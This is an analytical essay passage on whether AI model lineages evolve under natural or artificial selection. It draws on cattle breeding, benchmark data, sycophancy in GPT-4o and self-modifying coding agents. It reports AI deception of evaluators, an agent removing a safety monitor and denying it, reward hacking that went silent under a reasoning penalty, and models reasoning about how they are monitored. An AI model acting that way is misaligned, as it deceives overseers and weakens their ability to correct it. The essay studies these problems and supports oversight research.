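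Helping slows a lineage's growth in normal times, but it saves the lineage after a failure if people restore the helpful AIs first. If failures occur in 5 per cent of generations, helping reduces growth by 10 per cent, people judge perfectly which AIs are helpful, and AIs cannot restore themselves, selection favours lineages that are helpful half the time.

If people restore AIs indiscriminately, being helpful only lowers an AI's fitness. If it lowers fitness by 5 per cent per generation, the ratio of fully helpful to selfish AIs falls to about 8 per cent of its starting value after 50 generations. Cowen's expectation that AIs will evolve to please people is therefore plausible as long as AIs depend on people and people reward the helpful ones.

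Rewarding the right AIs is difficult when AIs can deceive. In one version of the model in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, an AI's fitness is the sum of its real usefulness and its success at fooling evaluators. Under the same assumptions about copying and limited fitness, both rise to the highest levels available. This result assumes that usefulness and deception evolve independently, so it leaves out the possibility that evaluators notice deception and reject the deceptive AIs. Choosing AIs by automated tests would remove the reward for fooling people, although AIs could still exploit faults in the tests.

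Cowen's second request was about principal-agent contracts. He suggested that a well-designed contract might get ideal work out of an AI that is indifferent to risk. An AI that dislikes risk will shirk somewhat, he said, and if it shirks altogether, people might stop investing in it. The closest thing in Lo and Zhao's model is a penalty that slows the copying of AIs caught acting selfishly. Moderate penalties favour real compliance, but when people's judgement is imperfect, very severe ones can make looking compliant or escaping control more advantageous for AIs. Unlike a contract, a penalty on copying works even if an AI doesn't respond to incentives.

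In the same model, the typical population takes between 600 and 2,200 AI generations after human controls end, depending on the conditions, to come close to the mix of behaviour that selection favours. Even 600 generations would take 150 years if each is a new version of a model and a developer releases four a year, but they might take days if each is a running agent starting a copy of itself. On this estimate, selection is far weaker among released models than among agents that copy themselves.

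Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real selection may operate through the organisations that develop and deploy AI, which their model leaves out. The model therefore can't settle the concentration objection, which is about those organisations. It does show that a model can represent people's preferences and still produce either reassuring or alarming results.

### Holstein cattle

The Holstein, the world's most widespread dairy breed, shows how much artificial selection can achieve with very few ancestors. *Copy number variations of the extensively amplified Y-linked genes, HSFY and ZNF280BY*, a study of bull fertility, traced all 192 of its Holstein bulls through the male line to four bulls born in the 1960s.

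Artificial insemination makes this possible by letting one bull father calves on thousands of farms. A bull named Pawnee Farm Arlinda Chief, born in 1962, had 16,000 daughters, 500,000 granddaughters and more than two million great-granddaughters. According to UC Davis, his chromosomes account for almost 14 per cent of the genome of American Holsteins.

Geneticists describe such a breed by its effective population size, which is the size of an idealised, randomly breeding population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain* reports an effective size of 96 for French Holsteins in 2017. That was about 0.003 per cent of the actual number of animals, which implies a population of roughly three million. *Genetic Diversity in the Italian Holstein Dairy Cattle* gives estimates of 39 for the United States in 2000, and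 of 49 for Italy and 114 for Canada between 2000 and 2007. Before breeders set up closed herdbooks, most cattle populations had effective sizes in the tens of thousands.

Judging by Holstein cattle, a small population can still allow substantial selection. *Ecuadorian Holstein-Friesian cattle paternal lineages* describes the genetic progress of specialised dairy breeds in recent generations as massive, and their loss of diversity as dramatic. By 2015 the average American dairy cow gave 22,393 pounds of milk a year, according to *How a genetic mutation from one bull caused the loss* (2016), although yields also depend on feed and care.

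Selection largely caused the low effective size. Rodríguez-Ramilo, Fernández and colleagues (2015), in *Genome-Wide Estimates of Coancestry, Inbreeding and Effective Population Size*, attribute the breed's rapid inbreeding to intense and accurate selection. Few bulls became ancestors because breeders rejected so many. A small number of surviving lineages is therefore poor evidence of weak selection. The same could be true of AI, since a list of released models leaves out the candidates developers rejected.

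Chief also shows that breeders can miss a harmful mutation. He carried one in APAF1, a gene that embryos need in order to develop. A calf with one faulty copy is healthy, but an embryo with two dies. Breeders wanted Chief's descendants for their milk and spread the mutation along with the useful genes. *Selected Monogenic Genetic Diseases in Holstein Cattle* attributes to the mutation an estimated 525,000 spontaneous abortions worldwide over 35 years and 420 million dollars in losses.

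About 8 per cent of Holsteins once carried the mutation. If carriers mated at random, roughly one embryo in 625 would have inherited two faulty copies, too few for farmers to notice among pregnancies that failed for other reasons. Breeders managed the whole population, but they selected for traits they could measure, and the mutation's effect wasn't among them. Once geneticists had identified the mutation, breeders could test for it and avoid it, and by 2015 the share of carriers had fallen to 2 per cent.

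Breeders can also protect diversity deliberately. Canada's higher effective size came after its breeding programme began to take account of how closely animals were related. Italy had no such control at the time. In the United States, breeding standards mark down animals closely related to the rest of the population, but according to *Effect of Artificial Selection on Runs of Homozygosity in U.S. Holstein Cattle*, some inbreeding is inevitable if selection is to be efficient.

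Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so cattle breeders could keep Chief's useful ones and discard the harmful one. Copying an AI model's weights, however, copies all its faults, and a developer has to train them out afterwards.

Holsteins fit the weak version of the objection better than the strong one. People chose the parents, and the breed changed greatly in the direction they chose. But dairy farmers, who compete with one another, paid for semen from bulls whose daughters gave more milk. A breeder who preferred hardier cows with lower yields would have had trouble selling to them.

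## How few the frontier model families are, and how alike

As of early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind make the highest-scoring AI models, with several other developers close behind. The concentration objection depends on there being few developers and lineages, but the breeder's arithmetic suggests that their number matters less than how much their models differ.

### How many developers

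Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines its results into an Intelligence Index. In mid-November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had 62, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 极客公园. Google's Gemini 4 Neon then entered in third place with 61.

The number of other developers at the frontier depends on the cutoff. In July, six developers had a model above 50 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). They were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, and the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z AI. Google was not among them. In early June, only two developers had passed that mark.

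In September Artificial Analysis made its tests harder. Claude Fable 5's score dropped from 60 to 50, although the model hadn't changed. The harder tests also cut the number of developers with models above 50 by four, leaving only Anthropic and OpenAI. Meta's best model scored 48. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows GPT-6 Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 on the old index, but the two tied on the new one.

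Rankings on individual tests can differ from the overall ranking. Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the whole index in October but still trailed models from SpaceXAI, Meta and Moonshot on a test of long office projects, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A looser definition would include every developer whose best public model matches the leader's from six months ago. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts Moonshot about three months behind the leader and Amazon about six. Adding Amazon and Google to July's six gives eight developers. The premise that only a few developers can build frontier models therefore holds under all of these definitions, which give between two and eight. For comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* draws on a catalogue of 687 models.

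Drift matters somewhat more if we count three developers rather than eight. By the rule of thumb for small populations, luck outweighs any advantage smaller than about a third with three developers, or about an eighth with eight.

### Lineages and releases

Anthropic has four lines of Claude models: Fable (the same underlying model as Mythos), Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. OpenAI has two current lines. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes one as being for the hardest projects and the other for everyday work. Google has the Gemini 4 series and a cheaper series called Flash. That makes eight lines at the three leading developers. But the lines within a company probably share much of their data and many of their methods, so it would also be reasonable to count one lineage per company, for a total of three.

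New versions arrive quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and two successors by November 9. OpenAI's Astra line went from GPT-6 in early September to GPT-6.2 in mid-November. In both cases, a new version took about eleven weeks, a rate of nearly five a year. OpenAI's cheaper line can change much faster. In September, GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after seven days, according to Artificial Analysis.

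Google's release pace is harder to summarise because it differs between model classes. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks, a pace that would produce about 30 a year if it continued. Yet the first of the four, Gemini 4 Argon, was Google's first model above the Flash class in more than seven months, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Meanwhile, the Flash series had produced four models in 106 days, Fortune (2026) reported. On one day in July, Google launched three variants, a Flash model, a lighter one and one for cybersecurity, according to Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026). Google aims to release a new Flash model almost every month, according to 9to5Google (2026).

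Many of these releases are small improvements. Neon, for example, scored one point more than Carbon and cost about 17 per cent less per task. On the earlier estimate from Lo and Zhao's model, selection among released models would still take at least 120 years at five releases a year, or at least 20 years at Google's autumn pace.

### Revenue, use and computing power

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue run rates, which extrapolate recent revenue to a full year. At the start of 2026, the two companies had a combined run rate of about $30 billion, including $9 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July, and OpenAI was above $40 billion in August. Anthropic's share of the combined total therefore rose from about 30 per cent to 62 per cent in roughly eight months.

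This is a problem for the strong version of the objection. Anthropic's revenue grew about sevenfold and OpenAI's about twofold. Under the drift rule, that difference is far too large to attribute to drift, even in a population of two. Customers can evidently choose decisively between two sellers.

It is much harder to tell what they were choosing. With only two companies, every difference between the companies correlates perfectly with growth, whether it is coding ability, tone or the size of the sales team. Coding is a good candidate because the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that programming brings in more than 70 per cent of API revenue (what customers pay to use models through their own software), according to 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

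Use is less concentrated than these revenue figures suggest. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, SemiAnalysis' Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly" but think competition now extends beyond it. They point to Fireworks, which runs open-weight models for customers and processes more than 40 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. The comparison somewhat overstates Fireworks' relative volume, because the OpenAI figure is months older and leaves out ChatGPT. Still, cheap models can account for a large share of tokens and a small share of revenue, so selection on the number of copies running could favour different models from selection on revenue.

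Outsiders can't calculate each company's share of training compute, the computing power used to make models, because the leading developers don't publish how much they use. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that they could start doing so today.

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending has been growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI chip capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Anthropic's share of that capacity must therefore be rising, unless it now pays more for each unit of computing than it used to.

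Counting AI chips by owner can mislead, because computing power that was training Claude would be counted as Google's. Google agreed to supply Anthropic with up to a million of its own AI chips and kept no right to take them back, according to 台灣產經新聞網, which also reports SemiAnalysis' view that this left Google short of chips for training.

### How alike the answers are

Eight developers could still offer very little variety if their models all behaved the same way. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with 100 open-ended requests based on real users' queries, such as asking for a slogan or a product description. They collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. A program then converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so the team could score how similar any two answers were.

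Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and their descriptions of a phone case shared whole phrases. Answers paired at random scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though Jiang and colleagues offer that range only as a guide to the scale.

Even two people describing the same phone case will write similar things. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of those pairs scored above 0.8, a mark the original study used for high similarity. Pairs in the original study passed that mark two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity. Nobody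 has put the same requests to a matched group of people, so we don't know how much of the similarity is unusual.

The critique also provides the most relevant evidence about the frontier, since its 15 models all came from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model was asked 50 times for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the answers compared it to a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Some answers made rarer comparisons, such as to a pickpocket or a glacier, and changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so the usual answer understates the variety that a model can produce.

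Shared mistakes are better evidence that models are alike than shared metaphors, because there are many ways to be wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer, using data from two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. On the other, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent at random.

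On the smaller leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, having the same developer raised the chance that they gave the same wrong answer by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more, and the most accurate models made the most similar errors. The study's regression predicts that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would give the same answer to about 74 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Part of the reason may be that strong models fail mainly on questions with one very tempting wrong answer, or on questions where the answer key is wrong.

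The same team simulated a job market to see what shared errors would do. Twenty employers each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation about 20 per cent got none, roughly the share expected with only five or six independent employers. Some employers used the same model by chance, but that alone would raise the figure only to about 3 per cent.

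A smaller study points the same way. The independent researcher Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, reports that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made highly correlated errors when they forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. The correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell in perfect step. The standard formula for averaging k equally good forecasts whose errors have correlation r gives

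effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For three models and r = 0.77 this is about 1.2, so consulting all three is barely better than consulting one. That weakens one of Hendrycks's reasons for expecting a varied population, that pooling different models gives better predictions. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, though, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

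Shared mistakes can also reveal that two models are related. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models from Meta's Llama family, one of which evidently builds on the other, gave the same wrong answer in 97 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87 per cent, which means they differed on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions both got wrong. Kim's team knows of no publicly stated connection between these two models. If there is one, counting lineages by company name would treat two close relatives as separate. Shared errors are not enough to build a full family tree, because accurate models without any such link also share many of them.

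### Where the leaders differ

Despite these similarities, the models differ greatly in some ways. Artificial Analysis asks models a wide range of factual questions. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the guessing rate is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. The table combines results from October and November 2026, with each model at its highest effort setting.

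| Model | Index score | Average cost per task | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | $4.00 | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 | $7.76 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | $10.04 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | $1.01 | 55% |

The scores lie within five points of each other, but the guessing rates range from 11 to 59 per cent. Gemini 4 Argon had guessed even less, at 4 per cent. On 100 questions, Carbon gives 58 right answers and about five wrong ones, and declines the other 37. A model that knew as much but guessed at Astra's rate would give about 25 wrong answers.

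The models therefore vary widely in at least one trait that matters for safety, and selection could act on that variation. But it is doubtful that selection favors models that guess less. GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second on Artificial Analysis's overall index, which includes this test, despite having the highest guessing rate of the four. Customers may also fail to notice the guessing, for the same reason that they miss flattering wrong answers.

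The models differ as much in price as in their tendency to guess. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task, more than six times as much as Astra. Other differences only show up in use. 极客公园 reports that eight minutes after Astra's release, the entrepreneur Matt Shumer called it basically unusable. Other prominent users also disliked it, despite its high scores.

The guessing rate also changes within a lineage. Google's rose from 4 per cent with Argon to 11 per cent with Carbon, four weeks later. OpenAI's Astra line rose from 50 per cent with GPT-6 to 59 per cent with GPT-6.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and the October results. These changes are small compared with the gap between the companies. Argon and Carbon would count as two variants in a tally of releases, but their guessing rates are much closer to each other than to those of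 OpenAI's models.

### What similarity can mean

An objector can argue that the correlated errors show too little variation for selection to act on. Hendrycks's supporters can reply that selection and imitation have already removed the alternatives. Similarity among the models is consistent with both arguments. Copying produced such similarity in the flattery example, and intense selection produced it in Holstein cattle.

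Models may also be alike because they learned from much the same human writing. Spiro found that the models tended to overestimate and underestimate the same topics that people did before ChatGPT was available. Competition among AIs can't have created biases that people already had, although it may have failed to remove them.

The families may instead be alike because only a few designs work well. Spiro lists 14 features of neural networks, each invented three to five times by different groups among roughly 20 major ones. One is attention, which lets a model weigh the parts of its input by relevance. These inventions may not have been fully independent, since AI researchers read each other's papers. Even so, the repetition suggests that the groups would have ended up with similar designs without any of them being driven out of business.

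History can help separate these explanations. Spiro counts 125 named architectures, or basic designs, between 2012 and 2024. In that record, new variants of recurrent networks, which work through a text one word at a time, stop in 2015, and transformers spread from 2017. The alternatives existed, but researchers chose against them, mostly by comparing results. This was selection, but how much of it was natural selection remains open.

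Probably nobody selects for the trait that the models share, because people don't buy an AI for its metaphors about time. The models most likely picked up the river metaphor from human writing, where it is a cliché. They could also have picked it up from each other, if developers trained them on text that other models had written. Jiang and colleagues mention that possibility but could not establish the cause. This kind of copying can spread a useless trait alongside useful ones, as the harmful APAF1 mutation spread with Chief's genes for milk.

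Customers pay for accuracy, so the finding that accurate models make similar errors fits the view that competition is making models more alike. It fits equally well with the explanation that some questions have a tempting wrong answer.

Guessing may be the most informative trait to watch, because the leading developers still differ so much in how often their models guess. If the market rewards models that always have an answer, Google will be under pressure to let its guessing rate rise towards its rivals'. If customers learn to value models that admit they don't know, the rates at OpenAI and Anthropic should fall. Google's and OpenAI's rates both rose in the autumn of 2026, but Google's rose alongside a ten-point gain in correct answers, and two changes in one season are too few to show a trend.

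## How a developer steers a model family, and the selection inside it

The guessing rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent between two versions of Google's Gemini 4. Google may have decided that the model was declining too many questions, or the rise may have been a side effect of some other change. Only a deliberate change counts as steering. The premise that developers choose what changes between versions therefore holds only to the extent that finished models match what their developers intended.

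A developer makes many choices before each release, mostly between variants that the public never sees. The table lists the steps for a typical generation of models, though companies differ in the details.

| Step | What varies | Who or what chooses | By which measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written aims | Rules and values for the model | Staff from several departments | Debate, complaints and past failures |
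| Small trial runs | Data and training settings | Researchers | Errors and test scores of small models |
| Main training run | The weights | An automatic procedure | Errors in predicting text |
| Fine-tuning | Example answers and rewards | Researchers, then a program that applies the rewards | Reward scores |
| Comparing candidates | Versions with different fine-tuning | Staff | Automated tests and hands-on trials |
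| Release tests | The new version against the current one | Managers | Safety tests and the reactions of a few users |
| Use | Models on the market | Customers | Ratings, complaints and continued use |
| Next version | Data, methods and weights to carry over | Researchers | Everything learned so far |

### Written aims

People's intentions matter most at the first step, when a developer describes how its model should behave. OpenAI publishes its description as the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The spec contains a few hard rules that users can't override, such as a refusal to help make a bomb, and many defaults that users can change, such as the model's tone. OpenAI usually aims to keep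 the spec no more than three months ahead of what its models already do.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives OpenAI's reason, which is that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, but he regretted that OpenAI had cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious, which it had classed as style.

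Anthropic's counterpart is a written constitution for Claude. 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report, treats OpenAI's revision as an echo of Anthropic's approach, but Mowshowitz writes that the constitution emphasises character and virtue, while the Spec consists of rules of action. Two developers can therefore make their models differ on purpose, even if they train them on much the same text.

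A developer can write down its aims for a model without achieving them. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the Spec. Training may lag behind the latest revision, may accidentally teach something that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company admitted in October that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the revised Spec. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

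### From trial runs to a candidate

Researchers can test data and settings on many small models, but they have far less choice in pretraining, the main run in which the full-sized model learns to predict text. Google used its largest pretraining run so far for Gemini 4 Argon, according to 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026). Even a very rich company can't repeat a run that size hundreds of times and keep the result it likes best.

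Fine-tuning costs much less, so variety returns at that step. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company fine-tunes the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains them on good answers written by people or existing models. Then it uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes higher-scoring kinds of answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users.

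A developer therefore steers indirectly, by choosing what to reward and finding out afterwards what the model has learned, because it can't write honesty into the weights. Training on answers from existing models can also pass on habits that nobody chose, just as a calf bred for milk yield inherits its parents' other traits too.

OpenAI tests many small changes separately and combines the successful ones in a single candidate model. Cattle breeders similarly combine useful traits from different animals. The method assumes that changes which help separately will also help together.

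The candidate then goes through automated tests, safety tests and what OpenAI's staff call "vibe checks", in which experienced testers talk to the model and judge how it behaves. If it does well, the company runs an A/B test, giving the candidate to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those for the current version.

### Variants that outsiders never see

Most of the variants in this process are never released, so counting developers or released models leaves them out. Five developers could together compare hundreds of candidates, and selection among those candidates could be intense even if selection between companies is weak. Developers rarely publish how many candidates they compare, but Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) counted some of them in *The Leaderboard Illusion*.

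One study examined Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a ranking that the press and the AI industry follow closely. The study covered about two million of these contests and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that the website let a few developers test several variants privately and publish only the best score. In one month before the release of its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants. Google, OpenAI and Amazon also used private testing extensively.

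Suppose five developers each released five models a year and tested 27 variants of every model. The public would see 25 of the 675 candidates each year.

The best of 27 candidates typically scores about two standard deviations above the average. That is strong selection if the scores reflect real differences, but some of the lead is luck. If Meta had entered 27 identical copies, and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of five points, the top copy would typically have scored about ten points too high. Singh and colleagues showed, using simulations and their own private variants, that choosing the best score inflates a developer's rating.

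The winning model may also leave no descendants. The version in the public ranking was not necessarily the one customers could use. If a developer enters one version and sells another, the votes favor a version that only promotes the product, and later models need not inherit its traits.

Votes can still influence later models, because developers receive data from the website and can train on it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test of similar requests rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the website's data, while 83 open-weight models received about 30 per cent between them. Concentration may therefore strengthen selection inside the largest developers, since each gets more feedback and can afford more candidates.

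Several members of the team worked for Cohere, an AI developer with its own models on the website, so they had a stake in the outcome. The team recommends publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time. Anonymous trials continued after the study. 字母榜 reports that Gemini 4 Argon appeared on the website as "3.8 Flash" in September 2026, about two weeks before its release.

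Private testing of this kind is artificial selection, because a developer's staff decide which variant to continue. But if they always continue the one with the most votes, the visitors' taste determines the result, much as customers' taste would have later, and the staff's own standards make no difference. In that case the weak version of the objection fails, because it assumes that developers choose by their own standards.

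### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of internal selection going wrong. The new version, which the company began releasing to ChatGPT users on April 24, flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment in its post-mortem was that this change and others, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A forum post, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), quotes part of the company's first explanation, that it had focused too much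 on short-term feedback.

OpenAI's tests before release did not catch the problem. The automated tests generally gave good results, but none of the release tests measured flattery. Users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had specifically asked them to check for flattery. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' impressions because the other results were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

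Users' approval was part of the reward in training and part of the measure in the A/B test, and the result of that test helped decide the launch. A model that pleased people in the moment had an advantage at all three points. The repeated checks gave less protection than their number suggests, because two of them shared a bias with the training. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery at the time, so OpenAI had selected a trait that contradicted its own written aims.

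By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flattering model had lasted less than a week, while the harmful mutation in Holstein cattle spread for decades. OpenAI also had an exact copy of the model's predecessor to restore, whereas a cattle breeder can't bring back last year's herd.

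The reversal is good evidence for the weak version of the objection, because OpenAI withdrew a model that its own trial had favoured. But it isn't a clean test, because users' complaints were among the reasons for the reversal, and OpenAI did not publish figures on whether the flattering model gained or lost customers.

The episode also supports the reply from internal selection, since nobody at OpenAI had set out to make a model that flattered people. The company caught the flattery within days because it was obvious. A version that flattered people half as much might have passed, and the next update would then have started from it.

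Afterwards OpenAI changed how it selects models. It began adding tests for flattery to its release process, promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and planned an extra trial phase for volunteers. These changes make another flattering model less likely, but they do less to prevent faults that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI concedes that its tests won't catch everything.

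### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Some faults get worse because a developer tries to remove them. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. One kind is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a coding model might write a program that passes the tests and does nothing else.

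Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent rarer, but features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

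If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start of training had become 126 by the end. Silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. The drop in suspicious words therefore greatly overstated the improvement in honesty, and the model's conduct did not improve.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty was why the model stopped mentioning it in the other run.

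This happened inside the training of one model, and no candidates competed, but the same measure would mislead a developer choosing between candidates. If Google had ranked its trial runs by how rarely the model's reasoning mentioned hacking, the run with the penalty would have risen in the ranking as its behaviour got worse. Google found the problem because it also checked the solutions themselves, independently of what the model wrote about them.

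### A program that breeds coding agents

In all these cases, people still decided which changes to try. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) automated that step too in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that a change would be an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests.

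Their system starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model and a program that gives it tools for reading and editing code. It then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. High scores raise an agent's chance, existing offspring lower it, and no agent's chance falls to zero.
2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes an improvement.
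3. The parent edits its own program to make the improvement, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It joins the archive if its program runs and it can still edit code. If not, the system discards it.

After 80 rounds, the system raised its score from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in existing software. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, a similar run raised the score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The underlying language models never changed, so the improvement came from better tools and working methods, such as having the agent review its own work. Some mediocre agents had useful descendants, and a version that kept no archive and always built on the latest agent did worse.

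No person chose any of the 80 modifications, which counts against the premise that developers choose what changes between versions. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think that such systems are edging towards an ecosystem scenario. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, pointing out that people chose the coding tests that largely determine which agents have offspring. None of the agents copied themselves outside the experiment. He contrasts the system with Tierra, a digital environment where parasites evolved as programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time without any human goal.

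Boudry is right that humans were in charge. The agents couldn't edit the rules for choosing parents or keeping the archive, and Zhang and colleagues ran them in an isolated environment under human oversight. But the rule for keeping the archive is closer to natural selection than to farming. A farmer would cull a cow that gave no milk, even if she was fertile. An agent with a poor score stays in the archive as long as it can still edit code, so its survival depends on being able to reproduce.

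Other systems automate more of the process. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two of them, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is. People can still set the tests in such systems, but once they stop choosing the changes, they can steer almost only through the tests, so a gap in the tests matters more.

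### Selecting on outward behaviour

Müller and colleagues think gaps are unavoidable because people who can judge complex AI only by its behavior may miss a very rare catastrophe. They add that a conflict between usefulness and controllability increases the risk.

Testing can miss rare catastrophic failures. If a developer runs 10,000 tests and sees no such failure, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in 10,000. A model that answers a billion requests a day could still fail up to about 300,000 times a day. Ten million tests without a catastrophic failure would lower that limit to about 300 a day, provided that the tests resemble real use.

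In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry repeats his and Friederich's answer that breeders managed for millennia without understanding genes. He accepts that people will probably have to judge AI by its surface features and that this is "not without risk".

Breeding shows that selection on outward behaviour can work, and dogs are an impressive result. But breeding also spread a harmful mutation through Holstein cattle. Such mistakes were tolerable for breeders because they spread slowly and did not affect most breeds, whereas a fault in an AI model is in every copy from the day of its release.

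Dogs also know nothing about kennel club rules, whereas a model can reason about how people are grading or monitoring it. OpenAI calls this metagaming and reports that it increased in safety tests, ability tests and games. The company considers this reasoning useful for many purposes and not harmful in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring. OpenAI also warns that the reasoning may not stay visible in what a model writes.

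Metagaming weakens the comparison with dogs even if AI has no selfish goals. If thinking about the grader helps a model score well, training can strengthen the habit even if nobody asked for it. The model may then behave well in a test partly because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's revised Spec, which Mowshowitz quotes, instructs the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real even when it seems to be in a simulation. The rule is sensible, but checking whether a model has learned it requires a test that the model doesn't recognise.

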